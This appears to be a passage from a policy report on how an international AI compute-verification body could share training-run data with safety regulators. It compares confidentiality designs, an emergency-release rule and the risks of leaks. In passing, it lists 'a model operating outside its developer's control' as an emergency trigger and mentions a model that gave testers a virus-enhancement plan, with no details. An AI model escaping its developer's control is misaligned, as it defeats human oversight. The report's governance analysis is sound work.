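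| Planned sharing | The verifier and safety regulators | Compliance and safety regulation | Tsunami warnings |

#### Compliance only

Suppose the example run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP is again subject to a cap of 5 × 10^25. In the strictest design, the verifier tells other governments only that the run was under the cap. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a similar rule for hardware. Developers or data-center operators would send a central authority a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec expects confidentiality to make developers more willing to take part, but rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no such authority exists.

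The verifier would also need rules for its own staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections and procedures for suspected breaches.

Restricting who receives data is more reliable than restricting how they use it. A government that learns how much compute its rival used for training can promise not to use that figure for military planning, but nobody could check whether it had influenced the government's next chip order. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives the American and Chinese governments everything the verifier receives, would therefore depend heavily on their good faith.

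#### National authorities as intermediaries

In the second design, companies report to their own government, which passes on totals and lets the verifier check samples. For example, a US agency might hold the full logs of American data centers, and a Chinese agency the logs of Chinese ones. Foreign inspectors would see less, and each government could use its companies' records for safety regulation under its own laws.

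The government itself may be cheating, so the verifier would need independent measurements, as the IAEA does. This design therefore reduces foreign access but can't end it. It also gives governments a detailed view of their companies' work, which they could use for purposes other than safety. A country with no AI regulator would have nobody to use the records for safety.

#### Release in emergencies

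An agreement could keep data secret in normal times but allow the verifier to release some of it in an emergency. The parties would have to define what triggers a release, what the verifier may disclose, who decides and how quickly. Clear triggers might include the theft of a model's weights, a model operating outside its developer's control or a large cyberattack in progress.

A six-day delay like the one after Fukushima could be far too long. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage says it is at least plausible that a small but important change to an AI system could create a crisis within hours, minutes or even seconds. A council that decides by consensus would probably be too slow, and the country concerned could block its decision.

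One solution would be to let the head of the verifier immediately send a short notice giving the building's location, the model's hash, the kind of danger and the time. The council could then decide within 48 hours whether to release more. The test-ban treaty also gives a party 48 hours to answer another party's request for clarification.

The IAEA has a contact point for nuclear emergencies that operates 24 hours a day (IAEA, 2011). In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) suggests that a similar center could help countries prepare for AI emergencies. The new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents might be able to carry emergency notices.

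#### Planned sharing with safety regulators

In the last design, the verifier regularly sends safety regulators an agreed list of facts. For the example run, these might be the developer's name, the model's hash, the date training ended and a compute range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could use them to check whether the developer had filed the safety documents the law requires, but not to judge the model's safety.

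What rival governments learn depends on which regulators receive the list. If the verifier sends it only to the developer's home regulator, they learn nothing. If the verifier sends it to every party's regulator, the design begins to resemble the test-ban network's open data, except that the list describes commercial and possibly military projects.

Brundage would go further and combine the two jobs in one institution. It would inspect data centers to make sure chips and model weights weren't leaving, and audit the AI systems trained or run in the largest ones against minimum safety and security standards. Brundage argues that this would assure everyone that their competitors were at least doing the basics. It would also avoid passing data between organizations, but the institution would hold all of the data itself.

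### An inspector finds signs of danger

Suppose an inspector is on site to check the run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector reruns one segment, and it doesn't match. To explain why, the developer opens its notes from that week, which show that engineers had gone back to an earlier checkpoint. The mismatch has an innocent explanation, and the run complies with the cap. But on the same page, the inspector reads that the model gave testers a workable plan for making a virus more contagious, and that the team decided to continue without adding safeguards.

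Who hears about the notes depends on the design:

| Design | Who the inspector's information may reach |
|---|---|
| Compliance only | The head of the verifier and authorized staff |
| National intermediary | The developer's home regulator |
| Emergency release | Named recipients, but only if the notes meet the definition of an emergency |
| Planned sharing | Safety regulators, but only if dangerous test results are on the agreed list |

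Under rules like the IAEA's, the inspector could tell the head of the verifier but probably couldn't warn anyone outside it. It's unclear whether the inspector could warn even the developer's own government. The IAEA reports inspection results to the country it inspected, but those results concern nuclear material. Its secrecy clause otherwise bars disclosure to "any State", with no exception for the country the information came from. An AI agreement should settle this explicitly.

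Emergency release might not help either. The model is still inside the building and has harmed nobody, so a trigger that requires actual harm wouldn't apply. If the trigger were any model that could cause great harm, inspectors would have to judge how dangerous models are, which they don't need to do to enforce a compute cap. This inspector is an expert in counting FLOP, so they may have misunderstood the notes. Perhaps the testers had removed the model's safeguards on purpose, or a biologist later found that the plan wouldn't work.

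The inspector could avoid that judgment by reporting only what the notes said. A workable rule might require the inspector to tell the head of the verifier about them the same day. The head would pass the observation, in confidence, to the developer's home safety regulator, which would have to confirm within a fixed time that it had looked into it. The observation would not change the compliance finding. Other governments would hear nothing unless the regulator failed to respond or the situation became an emergency.

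This rule might also protect the developer better than complete secrecy would. An inspector who believes many lives are at risk, and has no lawful way to warn anyone, has a strong reason to leak the notes to a journalist. One leak could end the parties' trust in the verifier. A narrow official channel gives the inspector a lawful way to give the warning.

The rule works badly if the government itself wants a dangerous model. Warning the regulator would only tell that government what the verifier had seen. If the verifier warned a rival government instead, it would hand over military intelligence obtained during a compliance check, much as Iraq feared. The verifier could tell its council that a safety notice remained unanswered without saying what the notice was about, but even that would reveal something. I see no rule that would protect both the public and the inspected country's secrets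 in this case.

If the check had run in a trusted cluster that output only "pass" or "fail", the inspector would never have seen the notes. The developer's secrets would have been safer, but nobody would have received a warning.

### Arguments for and against wider sharing

Early warning is the best reason to share verification data with safety regulators. The example run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its 26th day. If the verifier told a regulator that day, the regulator would have 64 days to ask questions before training finished. Without the notice, a regulator in a country with no reporting duty might not hear of the model until its release, and might never hear of it if the developer kept it for internal use.

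Sharing could also save developers from reporting the same facts repeatedly, but only if everyone counts compute the same way. In the earlier example, the same work came to 3.5 × 10^25 or 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the counting rules. If the treaty used a narrower definition than the EU, the developer could honestly give the verifier the lower figure and the European Commission the higher one. Regulators who compared the two without knowing that the definitions differed might suspect fraud.

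Espionage is the most serious objection, because every recipient is another possible source of a leak. If each recipient had an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients would be about 18 percent. The harm would depend on the record. Twenty regulators could hold a list of compute ranges without much danger, but a training transcript should not go to that many organizations.

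Developers might also become less candid. In the case above, the developer voluntarily showed the inspector its notes. If the notes then led to a fine, other developers would learn to leave mismatches unexplained or keep fewer notes, which would make both compliance and safety harder to check. Krawec describes an IAEA program in which countries volunteer information beyond what they must declare, such as extra trade data, and proposes something similar for AI developers. Few developers would volunteer much if it could be used against them. An agreement could forbid regulators from basing a penalty on information that a developer volunteered to the verifier, but still let them investigate on their own.

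Wider sharing can also concentrate power. An organization that knew where every large cluster was, saw what each was training and could declare a model unsafe would have enormous influence over AI companies and governments. In nuclear governance, the IAEA inspects sites but leaves punishment to countries and the UN Security Council. This division weakens enforcement, since a powerful country can block it, but it also limits what anyone could do by gaining control of the IAEA.

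Brundage says a verifier's credibility depends on all parties seeing it as concerned only with establishing the facts. This is a reason to be cautious about combining a verifier with a safety regulator, because a government that disputed the combined organization's safety judgments would have an excuse to dispute its chip counts too.

These arguments are stronger for some records than for others. Sending a few facts about each large run to the developer's home regulator would provide much of the early warning and reveal little to rivals. Transcripts and detailed logs should stay with the developer and the verifier except in an emergency.

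### What regulators already know

The European Commission would already have the total training compute for the example run, so it wouldn't need that figure from the verifier. Officials in California and New York probably wouldn't have it, so they would learn much more from the verifier's notice.

Even the Commission could benefit if the verifier told it whether a company's declaration was consistent with the verifier's evidence. A yes or no would be enough, without giving the Commission any new figures.

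The regulator could also share information with the verifier, but confidentiality law restricts this. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risks of AI systems and exercise their powers under the act. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

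These rules also limit data use by purpose, but the purpose is safety rather than treaty compliance. The Commission couldn't demand extra chip-hour records from a developer just because a treaty verifier wanted them. It might also have to delete files that the verifier would need for a later investigation. The verifier should therefore keep its own hashes of those files and require developers to keep the originals.

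The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act don't affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and EU countries may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American or Chinese safety regulator could qualify under such an arrangement. An international verifier isn't another country's regulator, so the EU would probably need to authorize sharing with it separately, either in the agreement or by amending the act.
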